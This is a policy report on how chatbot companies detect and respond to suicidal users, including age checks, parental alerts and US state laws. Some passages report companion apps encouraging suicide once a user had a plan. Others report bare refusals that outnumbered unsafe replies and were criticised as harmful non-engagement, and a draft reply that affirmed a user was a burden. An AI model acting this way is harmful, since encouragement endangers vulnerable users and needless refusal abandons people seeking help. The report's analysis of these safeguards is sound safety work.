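The best-known test of this fear is a randomised trial that Madelyn Gould and colleagues published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2005. They gave 2,342 students at six high schools in New York State two surveys, two days apart. For a randomly chosen half, the first survey included questions about suicide. Those students were no more distressed than the others, immediately afterwards or two days later, and no more likely to report suicidal thoughts. Depressed students and those who had attempted suicide before seemed, if anything, slightly better off for having been asked.

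The students answered a questionnaire at school, so the result does not apply perfectly to a teenager using a chatbot alone at night. But it is good evidence that asking the question is not dangerous. Responding to a "yes" is a separate problem, and a chatbot is less equipped for it than a school, which can send for a counsellor.

### Should the conversation stop?

A hard stop ends the exchange with a fixed refusal and a helpline number, so it can't produce a harmful sentence. The other actions all leave a language model writing to a person in crisis, and even a small error rate adds up over many messages. Stopping after the first risky message prevents the model from making errors later in the exchange. A hard stop is also easy to test and to explain to a court.

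The argument against a hard stop is that it may cut off a teenager who needed weeks to type the message. Most of the advice seekers in RAND's later survey had told nobody, so some users may have confided only in the chatbot. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off a user in a crisis may itself be a harm. They also quote McBain and colleagues, who wrote that a hard stop could be "taken as a missed opportunity". An and colleagues call a bare refusal harmful non-engagement, and in their tests such refusals outnumbered unsafe replies by more than nine to one.

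If a hard stop ends the conversation every time a girl mentions suicide, she will learn to hint at it instead or will move to an app with weaker safeguards. A hard stop is also a severe response to a false alarm. When most flags are wrong, most of the people it cuts off were not at risk, and some were asking how to help a friend.

Whether a hard stop is better than continuing the conversation depends on how good the chatbot's next reply would be. A hard stop would have been a clear improvement for the companion apps in the crisis-stage test, which often encouraged suicide once a user had a plan. The argument for continuing is much stronger for Claude with its consumer system prompt, though some versions still failed in up to one in ten of Anthropic's test conversations. No published trial compares how users fare after a hard stop with how they fare after a supportive reply, so neither side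 can show that its approach leads to better outcomes.

A chatbot can refuse to provide content without ending the conversation, and much of the argument for ending it supports only the refusal. The chatbot can always refuse to discuss suicide methods, however the user phrases the request, and still ask whether they are safe. OpenAI trains its models to do roughly this, refusing the unsafe part of a request and responding cautiously to the rest.

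Ending the conversation should still be an option as a last resort. If the output classifier has blocked several replies in one conversation, the chatbot is failing and should stop. Even then, the final message can name a person to contact, give a helpline and tell the user when they can come back.

### Do people use the helplines they are shown?

Neither Anthropic's account of its banner nor OpenAI's accounts of its referrals include figures on how many people go on to contact a helpline. This is a serious gap, because nearly every safeguard in the industry ends by giving the user a phone number to call.

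Before ChatGPT, Adam Jaroszewski, Robert Morris and Matthew Nock (2019) ran a trial on the app that Koko operated at the time, where classifiers picked out users whose posts suggested a crisis. Only about a fifth of those users said they were very likely to use the crisis services the app suggested, and a common reason for reluctance was that they just wanted to chat by text. The app also gave some users, chosen at random, a short automated exercise that addressed their reasons for not calling. Among those who answered questions a few hours later, the exercise was associated with a 23% increase in the use of crisis services. More than half did not answer, so the true effect could be quite different. Still, the result suggests that a company can get more people to call by doing more than displaying a phone number.

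Saltz and Leibowicz report that some people with experience of suicidal crises avoid helplines because they fear being hospitalized against their will. Anthropic's help page addresses this fear by explaining that helplines generally keep conversations confidential unless there is immediate and serious danger, and that responders will usually try to work with the caller first. A chatbot could give the same explanation when a message is flagged.

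Other users simply prefer the chatbot. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* lists this preference among the problems companies have not solved. Clinics have found that a "warm handoff", in which one professional introduces the patient to the next, works better than an electronic referral for adolescents with depression or anxiety. A chatbot can't accompany the user in person, but it can imitate parts of a warm handoff by opening the helpline's text chat with one tap, helping with the first sentence and staying available while the user waits.

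### Human review

When a flag calls for more than a reply, the next step is for a person to read the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which mainly concerns violence towards others, the company's reviewers work under privacy and security rules and look at the flagged text together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. For self-harm, a small team reviews cases before OpenAI alerts anyone, and the company aims to complete this review in under an hour (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026).

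A human reviewer can tell a short story from a confession more reliably than a classifier can, and can stop a false alarm before it reaches a family. But review takes time and reduces privacy, because a stranger reads the conversation. An hour is a long wait for somebody in acute danger, even if it's fast for a company with hundreds of millions of users. Like the chatbot, the reviewer has only the text and can't see or hear the person.

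Human review helps only with the cases that reach reviewers. In October 2026, testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* discussed suicidal thoughts explicitly on new accounts linked to a parent's, and the parent accounts received no alert. Outsiders can't tell whether the classifier or the reviewers missed these cases.

### Trusted contacts

In May 2026, OpenAI began to let adults name one person whom it may alert. Alerts to the parents of teenagers, which came first, follow different rules. The adult version works like this:

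1. The user picks a contact aged 18 or over in the settings, and that person has a week to accept.
2. If automated systems detect a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also suggests ways for the user to reach out first.
3. Reviewers read the conversation and decide whether the concern is serious.
4. If it is, the contact gets a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or in the app. It says that suicide came up in a worrying way and encourages them to check in. It contains no part of the chat.

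The second step, notifying the user, is unusual. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* states that if the user does not get this notice, the conversation will not go to reviewers and the contact will not be alerted. This is fair to the user, who chose the arrangement and can see it operating, but it also gives someone who has decided not to accept help a chance to take back what they wrote.

The case of Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide at 29, illustrates the argument for such alerts. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that she confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. An alert to any of them would have told them about those thoughts, though nobody can say whether it would have prevented her death.

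People who have been suicidal seem to want the option of choosing a contact in advance, while they are thinking clearly. Ursula Whiteside, who runs a suicide prevention nonprofit, held focus groups with members of its peer support groups, and they liked the idea. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, doubts the feature will reach people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts. People who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, and naming a contact means asking to burden someone. Whiteside and Lockman spoke to NPR for *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026).

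Few users may know about the feature yet. The NPR reporter and her editor had never had a notice about it, and neither did a colleague who opened a new account. When the colleague asked ChatGPT's voice mode about it, it suggested that she was thinking of a different app. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no number. The feature did not yet work in voice conversations, though OpenAI said ChatGPT may suggest it to someone who types about suicidal thoughts. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins University would prefer to offer it to everybody before any emergency. That seems right, because it is hard for someone in a crisis to search a settings menu and then wait for another person to accept an invitation.

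The choice of contact also matters, because a partner may be the reason for the distress and a friend may be asleep. OpenAI tells users not to rely on the feature in an emergency.

### Emergency services

If a user writes that a suicide attempt is under way, a helpline number and an email to a sister may both come too late. Only emergency services can reach a stranger's home within minutes. Axios contrasted chatbots with human therapists, who have to report a patient in danger. The Habib family's complaint that ChatGPT did not alert anyone reflects a similar expectation.

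OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation shows an imminent and credible risk to other people. In August 2025, it said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because the conversations are private. In the most serious of these cases, ChatGPT directs the user to seek emergency help instead. As of early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no AI company that was referring self-harm cases to the police.

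Companies have good reasons to hesitate before sending the police. They may know only roughly where a user is. A police visit can be frightening and may end in an involuntary hospital stay, and for members of some minorities it carries a real risk of violence. If users learn that disclosing suicidal thoughts can bring police to their home, the most frightened may stop disclosing them, and the chatbot would lose its chance to help.

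The number of users makes all of this harder. If OpenAI called emergency services for one in a hundred of the roughly 1.35 million users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week, it would make 13,500 calls a week worldwide, and even a careful team would get many of those wrong.

Connecting the person to a helpline is a better default than having the company call emergency services. Helpline staff can talk to the caller, judge the danger with far more information than a chat log contains, and call an ambulance if necessary. In the rare case where a user describes an attempt in progress and will not contact anyone, allowing the company to call emergency services only if a trained reviewer approves seems more defensible than promising never to call.

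### One exchange from flag to reply

Suppose Dana, a 19-year-old student, is using a chatbot to outline an economics essay late one evening. After a few messages about being tired, she writes that her family would have less to worry about without her, then asks for a better opening paragraph.

The input classifier scores the message together with the earlier ones. The score is above the low threshold for a banner but below the much higher threshold for human review. The software shows a banner with a helpline, switches to a more careful model, adds an instruction to ask about suicide directly, and holds the reply until the output classifier has checked it.

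The first draft is kind but includes the line "I can see why you feel you're weighing them down." The output classifier flags that line for agreeing that Dana is a burden. A second model removes it and keeps the rest. Dana sees, "That's a lot to be carrying while you're trying to finish an essay. When you say they'd have less to worry about without you, are you thinking about suicide?"

If she answered that she only meant the cost of her rent, the chatbot would say it was glad it had asked and return to the opening paragraph. She would have had to answer one awkward question because of the false alarm.

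Instead she writes that she does think about it, and that tonight is worse than usual. This message scores above the threshold for review. In the spring she named her older sister as her trusted contact, so the company notifies her that it may alert her sister. The next reply goes through the same checks and reads: "I'm really glad you told me. Feeling like a burden hurts, but it doesn't mean you are one. Is there anything near you that you might use to hurt yourself? If so, could you put it out of reach, or go somewhere else for now?"

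Dana says she has moved to the kitchen. The chatbot suggests she text her sister, "Rough night. Can you call me?" It adds that she can call or text 988 at any hour, and that it will still be there while she waits for an answer. Her sister has already phoned by the time a reviewer reads the conversation and approves the alert forty minutes later.

If Dana had never opened the settings menu, she would have had no alert to approve, and getting help would have depended on her sending the text or calling the number.

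## What changes when the user is under 18?

If Dana were 16, she could not name her older sister as a trusted contact in ChatGPT, because OpenAI offers that feature only to adults. An alert could go only to a parent or guardian who had linked an account to hers. Stricter rules would also apply to what the chatbot may write to her, but only if the company knew or guessed that she was under 18.

### How a company decides that a user is a minor

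The simplest way to check a user's age is to ask. Anthropic makes every new user of Claude affirm that they are at least 18, and OpenAI accepts a date of birth, but a 14-year-old can give a false answer to either.

OpenAI added age prediction, a model that estimates from behaviour and account data whether a user is under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists some of the signals: how long the account has existed, what time of day someone uses it, patterns of use over time, and the age the user gave. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics of conversation. The prediction can override the date of birth the user gave, and it can change, so an account may move between the adult and teen versions.

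The third method is verification, which OpenAI mainly offers to adults who end up in the teen version. An outside company, Persona, asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days and sends OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate.

An ID is the most reliable of these age checks, but some people don't have one and others won't upload it. A selfie is easier to provide but less exact. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested face-based age estimation in 2024, a leading program was off by an average of about three years on a set of visa photographs. Newer programs may do better, but an error of that size can put a 17-year-old's age at 20 or a 19-year-old's at 16.

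OpenAI's two pages on age prediction give no error rates. The only public error rate comes from a Wall Street Journal report, which The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* summarises. At one stage the system misclassified minors as adults about 12% of the time, and ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week. At that rate, about 12 million minors a week would have had adult settings. The system may have improved since.

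### What happens when the guess is wrong

When ChatGPT classifies a teenager as an adult, it applies the adult rules. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. If that rate also held for minors, it would mean about 18,000 of the 12 million minors misclassified as adults.

Mistaking a teenager for an adult can also turn off protections that a family has already set up. When ChatGPT identifies a linked teen account as belonging to an adult, the parental controls and alerts stop. OpenAI notifies both the parent and the account holder, but the account holder has to correct the error by verifying their age, and a 16-year-old who prefers the adult version may not do so.

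An adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a teenager keeps the account but loses some content and features. If the account has moved from the adult version, OpenAI sends an email and a prompt to verify the user's age. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who objected that proving their age invaded their privacy. Verification is also not available for every account. A misclassified adult would presumably also lose access to trusted contacts, which matters if she is in crisis.

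OpenAI says it defaults to the safer experience when it is unsure of someone's age. This puts more adults in the teen version. Suppose that 100 million of 900 million weekly users are minors, that the system finds 88% of them, and, purely for illustration, that it wrongly flags 5% of adults. The teen version would then hold 88 million minors and 40 million adults, so nearly a third of its users would be adults. Lowering the threshold for flagging someone as a minor would misclassify even more adults, so a company cannot simply keep lowering it.

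Suicide safeguards do little harm to an adult who is mistaken for a minor. The adult gets a more careful reply about self-harm, which is less harmful than a teenager getting a careless one. Adults complain most strongly about other restrictions, such as those on sexual content. A company could avoid much of the conflict between protecting teenagers and restricting adults by applying the stricter suicide rules to everyone and using age only to decide the other restrictions.

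### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. It is a mode of the ordinary app, and it works like this:

1. ChatGPT puts a user in the mode automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18.
2. The model applies OpenAI's rules for under-18s, which sit on top of the rules for everyone.
3. The app adds its own limits, such as filters on sensitive content and reminders to take a break.
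4. A parent can link an account to set quiet hours, turn off certain features and receive alerts. The first three steps apply whether or not a parent does this.
5. The mode ends when ChatGPT determines that the user is 18.

The filters reduce graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, content that promotes extreme dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent role-play. OpenAI's January description of its teen protections also listed depictions of self-harm. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the chatbot should not use romantic language with a teenager, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it is conscious or has feelings. These rules address the kind of attachment that Sewell Setzer's mother described in her lawsuit.

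ChatGPT for Teens can discuss suicide, despite the headline of Ortutay (2026), *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn't talk about sex or suicide*. OpenAI restricts harmful content about suicide and trains the model to encourage teenagers to contact parents, teachers, counsellors or other trusted people when they seem to need support.

#### What the under-18 tests report

OpenAI began publishing separate test results for under-18s in August 2026. Its system card for that month's models, *GPT-5.6* (2026), gives the share of replies that met the teen rules on deliberately difficult cases. The table shows three of the six categories.

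| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.7% | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| Emotional reliance | 93.7% | 92.1% | 92.7% |
| Eating disorders | 63.5% | 80.8% | 81.0% |

The self-harm scores are high, but OpenAI cautions that none of these figures estimates how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use. It also found no statistically significant difference between the new and old models. The number of test cases was probably small, since even a 17-point rise for eating disorders was not significant.

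The same card also includes simulated conversations about self-harm in which the user pushes back. In these, 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages complied with OpenAI's policies, down from 96.7% for the model it replaced. This test was not specific to teenagers, and OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the model with real users. But OpenAI's standard tests, which appear to include the under-18 ones, score only the last reply in a fixed conversation, so a score of 98.7% on such a test is weak evidence of how the model would respond to a teenager who argues with it for an hour.

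In September, the GPT-6 Astra card reported that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six under-18 categories, with the largest gains in eating disorders and in age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. If the test was the same, the gain on self-harm must have been small, because GPT-5.6 Sol had already scored 98.7%. OpenAI later added results for two cheaper models. GPT-6 Sol improved in every category, while GPT-6 Luna scored slightly lower than its predecessor on self-harm, though the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists several cards and updates since then, so these scores describe older versions.

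These tests check whether a reply breaks a rule, so they might not penalise a chatbot for missing a hint. In SAFE-Teen, telling models that the user was a teenager barely changed how often they missed hints.

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch and rated it an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual role-play, but other protections failed and some got worse. In NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026), Tom Siegel, who runs the institute, recommended that teenagers not use ChatGPT. The institute's rating does not contradict OpenAI's self-harm score, which covers only the model, because the rating covers the finished product and much more than suicide.

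### Companies that keep minors out

Anthropic does not allow anyone under 18 to use Claude. If a user mentions being under 18, a classifier flags the conversation for review, and Anthropic disables the account once it has confirmed that the user is a minor. In December 2025, Anthropic said it was also developing a classifier to detect subtler signs that a user is underage.

Common Sense Media's *Claude* describes a test of this policy using accounts for users aged 13 to 17. Claude often asked for the user's age before discussing a sensitive subject, and when testers avoided the question, it assumed they were teenagers and adjusted its replies. But it asked inconsistently, its caution did not carry over to a new chat, and it kept talking to users who had given substantial evidence that they were under 18. The testers used models from early 2026, and the new classifier may have changed this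 behavior.

In the same test, Claude handled open signs of crisis well. It offered a way to call or text 988 from the app and stayed firm when testers pushed back. A teenager who gets past the ban may therefore still receive a good reply, but it won't be written for their age, and no parent can link an account. A company that bans minors has less reason to build age-specific replies or account linking for parents.

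In October 2025, a year after Sewell's mother sued, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day, then reduced the limit. Teenagers could still use other features, such as making videos and stories with the characters. The company said it would identify minors with its own age model and outside tools, including Persona.

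Meta also separates characters from its general assistant. In January 2026 it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until it had a new version with parental controls. The pause would also apply to people who claimed to be adults but were flagged as suspected minors by Meta's age prediction. Teenagers kept access to the Meta AI assistant. These settings may well change again, because TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) reports that a New Mexico court ordered Meta in August to overhaul its protections for teenagers, including those for chatbots.

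Google allows younger users than the other companies do. Teenagers can use Gemini under stricter content rules, and parents can give children under 13 access through Google's Family Link controls. Common Sense Media rated both the teen and under-13 versions "High Risk" in September 2025 because they seemed to be the adult product with some safety features added.

| Company | Position on minors | Main weakness |
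|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Admits ages 13 to 17 in a stricter mode | Depends on recognising them |
| Anthropic | Bans them from Claude | Those who get in have no teen mode or parent alerts |
| Character.AI | Ended open-ended chat for them in November 2025 | They may move to another companion app |
| Meta | Announced a pause on AI characters in January 2026, but not on its assistant | They can form an attachment to an assistant too |
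| Google | Admits teenagers, and younger children with a parent's consent | Common Sense Media found an adult product underneath |

### Do bans work, or do teenagers go elsewhere?

A ban on minors can fail because the company does not identify them or because they switch to a worse service. The Claude test is evidence of the first problem. The closest evidence of the second comes from other industries.

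In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), David Lang and colleagues studied American states that required pornography sites to check ages. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, while searches for the largest site that did not comply rose by 48%. Searches for VPNs, which can hide a user's location, rose by 24%. The researchers could not separate teenagers from adults, many of whom did not want to show an ID. Still, a large part of the demand seems to have moved to the site with fewer rules.

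Companies can find many underage accounts when the law requires it. Meta blocked more than 750,000 under Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, according to TechRepublic. That number does not measure how many of the teenagers opened new accounts or switched to another service.

Whether moving is harmful depends on where teenagers go. Judging by the crisis-stage test, a teenager who left Character.AI for ChatGPT would probably be safer, but one who left for an obscure companion app with no filter would not. Pew's survey found that 9% of American teenagers used Character.AI just before its ban, enough for researchers to ask them where they went. Without such a study, a ban on companion characters looks easier to defend than a ban on general-purpose chatbots, because companion characters are more dangerous and safer substitutes are easy to find.

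A sudden ban can also hurt a teenager who is attached to a character, especially if they are already suicidal. Character.AI's gradual reduction in hours was a sensible precaution, though nobody has shown that it helped.

### How an alert reaches a parent

OpenAI introduced alerts to parents in September 2025. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* sets out the current rules:

1. A parent or a teenager sends an invitation, and the other has to accept it. A teenager can link to only one parent or guardian at a time.
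2. Alerts are on by default once the accounts are linked, but it can take a few hours before the system is able to send them.
3. If automated systems detect possible self-harm, specially trained reviewers look at the situation and decide whether the concern is serious.
4. If it is, the parent gets an email, text message or notification on their phone.

The alert briefly describes the type of concern and may list sources of support. It does not include any of the chat, and OpenAI's support staff will not provide a transcript on request. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Launches Parental Controls for ChatGPT After Teen's Death* (2025), the company wants parents to know enough to start a conversation while the teenager keeps some privacy.

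OpenAI has since added other triggers for parental alerts. In July 2026 it began to alert parents when it bans a linked account for violent activity, and with the August launch it added signs of disordered eating.

Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time. If the teenager does it, the alerts stop and OpenAI notifies the parent. This notice is useful because a teenager who suddenly unlinks may be hiding something, though they may just as easily want some privacy.

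Adults who have named a trusted contact get a warning before ChatGPT alerts that person. OpenAI's help page describes no such warning for teenagers, so they may first learn of an alert when a parent brings it up.

OpenAI accepted in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that it would sometimes raise a false alarm, and said it was better to alert a parent than to stay silent. This means it considers a missed alert worse than a needless one, so under the earlier rule, its probability threshold for alerting a parent should be below 50%. OpenAI also said it was working out when to contact emergency services if it could not reach a parent.

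### Why so few alerts may arrive

An alert needs a linked account, a correct flag, a reviewer who agrees and a parent who looks at the message. Suppose that 10% of teenagers have linked accounts, that the system detects 80% of serious cases, and that reviewers approve 90% of those. Alerts would then go out in:

0.10 × 0.80 × 0.90 ≈ 7% of serious cases

Perfect detection would raise this only to 9%, whereas having half of all teenagers link their accounts would raise it to 36% with no improvement in detection. These figures are invented, because OpenAI has not published the real ones. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky asked OpenAI how many families have linked accounts, how long alerts take and how often the system fails to send one. They expect low uptake, since most families do not understand or adopt parental controls on social media. Alerts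 cannot cover teenagers who are logged out or have given a false age, and Torney and Radesky also asked how well OpenAI detects them.

The October test suggests that linked accounts have problems too. Testers explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and none produced an alert. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports two alerts across 450 prompts overall, and adds that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its linking process.

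Two alerts in 450 prompts doesn't give a failure rate, because one conversation contains many prompts and not all of them called for an alert. The lack of alerts on the 12 new accounts is more informative. If each account had an independent, even chance of producing an alert, all 12 would produce none only about once in 4,000 tries, so bad luck is a poor explanation. A shared cause is possible. The testers may have written their messages during the first few hours, before the system could send alerts, or reviewers may have judged that the concerns were not serious enough. Repeating the test on accounts linked for a week would separate the timing explanation from the others.

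Even if the delay explains everything, it is a serious flaw. Some parents will link accounts because they have just become worried, and they may need an alert most on the first evening.

### What a parent can do, and what a teenager may stop saying

The best argument for alerting parents is that they can act in ways a chatbot cannot, but often do not know that their child is having suicidal thoughts. *Parent-Adolescent Agreement About Adolescents' Suicidal Thoughts* (Jason Jones and colleagues, 2019) compared interviews with more than 5,000 American adolescents aged 11 to 17 and their parents. Half of the parents whose children reported thoughts of killing themselves did not know about those thoughts.

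But teenagers have reasons for keeping quiet. Konstantin Cigularov and colleagues (2008) asked 854 high school students in Colorado what would stop them from seeking help. The main barriers included feeling unable to discuss problems with adults, believing they could cope alone, and fearing hospitalization. An alert removes none of these barriers, and the teenager still has to have the conversation they were avoiding, at a time they didn't choose.

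Teenagers may also stop confiding in the chatbot. The best evidence on this comes from medicine. Carol Ford and colleagues (1997) randomly assigned 562 California high school students to hear a recording of a doctor's visit in which the doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised it with exceptions such as danger to the patient, or did not mention it. Of the students who heard either promise, 46.5% said they would be willing to disclose sensitive information, compared with 39% of those who heard no mention of confidentiality. Fewer students said they would return to the doctor who listed exceptions (62%) than to the one who promised complete confidentiality (72%), but only 53% would return to the one who did not mention it.

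These answers were about an imaginary doctor and were given long before chatbots, but they suggest that a company loses some trust by telling teenagers it may alert a parent, and more by leaving them to guess. When a parent and teenager link their accounts, and again when the teenager first mentions suicide, ChatGPT could explain that the parent cannot read the chats, but that OpenAI may contact the parent if a reviewer thinks the teenager is in serious danger.

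For some teenagers, a parent is part of the danger. Caitlin Ryan and colleagues (2009) surveyed 224 lesbian, gay and bisexual young adults. Those who recalled strong family rejection in adolescence were 8.4 times as likely to report a suicide attempt as those who recalled little or none. The survey relied on memory and cannot prove that rejection caused the attempts, but it is a good reason not to assume that every parent will respond with care. Withholding the transcript from parents only partly protects such a teenager, because a hostile parent can demand to see the phone.

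Because linking is voluntary, a teenager who is unsafe at home can decline the invitation, unless someone forces them to accept. This is the strongest argument against making alerts compulsory. Voluntary linking also means that teenagers with the most supportive parents are probably the most likely to have alerts.

OpenAI could reduce the harm of alerting parents without giving up the benefit. It could let a teenager name a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, and offer to help them tell a parent themselves before the alert goes out. That offer also warns the teenager and gives them time to deny everything, so reviewers should skip it when an attempt seems close. If the conversation describes violence by the linked parent, reviewers should first contact the second adult or a child protection worker and delay the alert to the parent. OpenAI's public rules do not mention a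 separate procedure for this case.

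## What does the law require of chatbot companies?

Until late 2025, American chatbot companies mostly decided for themselves whether to look for suicidal users and how to respond to them. Twelve states now have laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). All twelve require companies to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to crisis services. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

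### California's SB 243

California's SB 243 has applied since 1 January 2026. *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a companion chatbot more broadly than the everyday meaning, as any AI system that gives human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Bots used only for purposes such as customer service, research or technical assistance are exempt. The law probably covers ChatGPT, because some people treat it as a friend as well as using it for research. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, also thinks the definition may capture tutors and general assistants.

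A company that offers such a chatbot in California must:

- maintain a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a helpline or crisis text line
- publish details of the protocol on its website
- report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year from July 2027, giving the number of referrals and describing its protocols
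- warn that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors
- remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A family would have to show that the violation caused the injury. They might also struggle to prove a violation, because the main duty is to maintain a protocol. A company with a good protocol that failed in one conversation could argue that it had complied.

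In September 2026 California added SB 1119, named "Adam's Law" after Adam Raine. Under the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm must, from July 2027, either notify a linked parent or offer the child a direct connection to a helpline. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports the parental alert as a requirement rather than one of two options. The company should not notify the parent if that risks serious harm to the child, and if it does notify them, it must tell the child. OpenAI's current help page describes neither of these protections.

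SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's rules for known minors. The deletion has no delayed start date, so it presumably takes effect on 1 January 2027, six months before most of the replacement rules. During those six months, California would not require break reminders for teenagers, though the suicide protocol would still apply.

### New York and the other states

New York's companion law took effect first, on 5 November 2025, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. Its definition is narrower than California's, covering only systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue about personal matters (AGORA, *New York Senate Bill S3008C*, 2025). The law exempts systems that companies primarily design and market for efficiency, research or technical assistance, so the maker of a general-purpose chatbot could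 plausibly argue that its product is not covered.

A second New York law, S9051B, closes much of that gap for minors from January 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) quotes a definition that covers any generative AI system with "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". A chatbot for customer service or research is exempt only if it cannot discuss anything else.

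The table compares these laws with those of three other states.

| Law and start date | Trigger | Required response | Rule for minors | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York companion law, November 2025 | User expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Referral to crisis services | None | Up to $15,000 a day |
| California SB 243, January 2026 | Same | Same | Break reminder every three hours | Private suits, at least $1,000 per violation |
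| Hawaii, July 2026 | Same | Reasonable efforts to refer | Permanent AI label or hourly reminders; screen-time tools | State enforcement only |
| Oregon, January 2027 | Suicidal or self-harm thoughts or intent | Referral, then further intervention if the user continues | Break reminder every three hours | Private suits |
| Washington, January 2027 | Suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including eating disorders | Referral, plus measures against harmful replies | Hourly reminder that it is AI | Private suits |
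| New York S9051B, January 2027 | Chatbot is open to minors or to users of unchecked age | Removal of twelve kinds of unsafe feature, including encouragement of self-harm | The whole law concerns minors | Up to $25,000 per violation |
| California SB 1119, July 2027 | Credible and imminent threat from a child | Alert to a linked parent, or direct link to a helpline | By default, one hour per session and two hours a day | Up to $15,000 per child, plus private suits |

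Washington courts can also award up to three times the actual damages, with a cap of $25,000 on the increase, according to Mondaq.

Some laws target encouragement directly. The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* forbids anyone to develop or deploy AI in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage suicide or self-harm. This ban will rarely apply to mainstream chatbots, because their makers are trying to prevent such replies. Since January 2026, New Hampshire has made certain harmful chatbot communications to children a crime and grounds for a lawsuit (Plural Policy's *HB 143* (2025)).

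Responsibility usually falls on the company that offers the chatbot to the public. The Hawaii Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026) expressly protects a model's developer when another company builds a companion app on the model. A small app maker therefore can't assume the large AI company behind its model has met these duties.

### Congress and other countries

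The United States has no federal equivalent. The GUARD Act, a Senate bill introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots encourage suicide. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) describes Congress as doing little to regulate AI. President Trump has warned states against regulating it, but his administration asked Congress not to override state laws that protect children from harmful chatbots, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026).

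The European Union's AI Act bans systems that exploit a person's age or other vulnerability in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI, but does not specifically require them to detect suicidal thoughts. Britain's Online Safety Act protects children from content that encourages suicide. Parliament designed it mainly for search engines and platforms where users share content, so some one-to-one chatbots fell outside it. The government said in February 2026 that it would close this gap.

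Australia's industry codes have applied to companion chatbots since March 2026. They require companies to keep children away from sexual content and material that encourages suicide or self-harm, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed requiring companies to have a person take over the conversation when a user states an intention to attempt suicide, and to contact a guardian or emergency contact.

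### What counts as "evidence-based"?

Oregon requires "evidence-based" methods for detecting suicidal thoughts or intent in a user's messages, while California and Hawaii require them for "measuring suicidal ideation". California's clause is in the section on annual reports, so a company might argue that the clause covers only the figures it reports to the state. That argument would be harder to make in Hawaii, where the clause is among the general duties.

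None of the three statutes specifies what evidence is enough. Clinicians have evidence for tools such as the ASQ and the Columbia scale, but these depend on someone asking set questions and getting answers. A classifier usually works from whatever the user wrote.

A chatbot could ask the questions from a clinical scale, but evidence from nurses and patients does not show that a teenager would answer a chatbot the same way. Asking them might also conflict with other rules. SB 1119 will require measures to stop most chatbots from trying to diagnose or treat a child, and Connecticut restricts chatbots that could offer mental health services to minors. Asking about suicide is not a diagnosis, but scoring the answers on a clinical scale comes closer to one.

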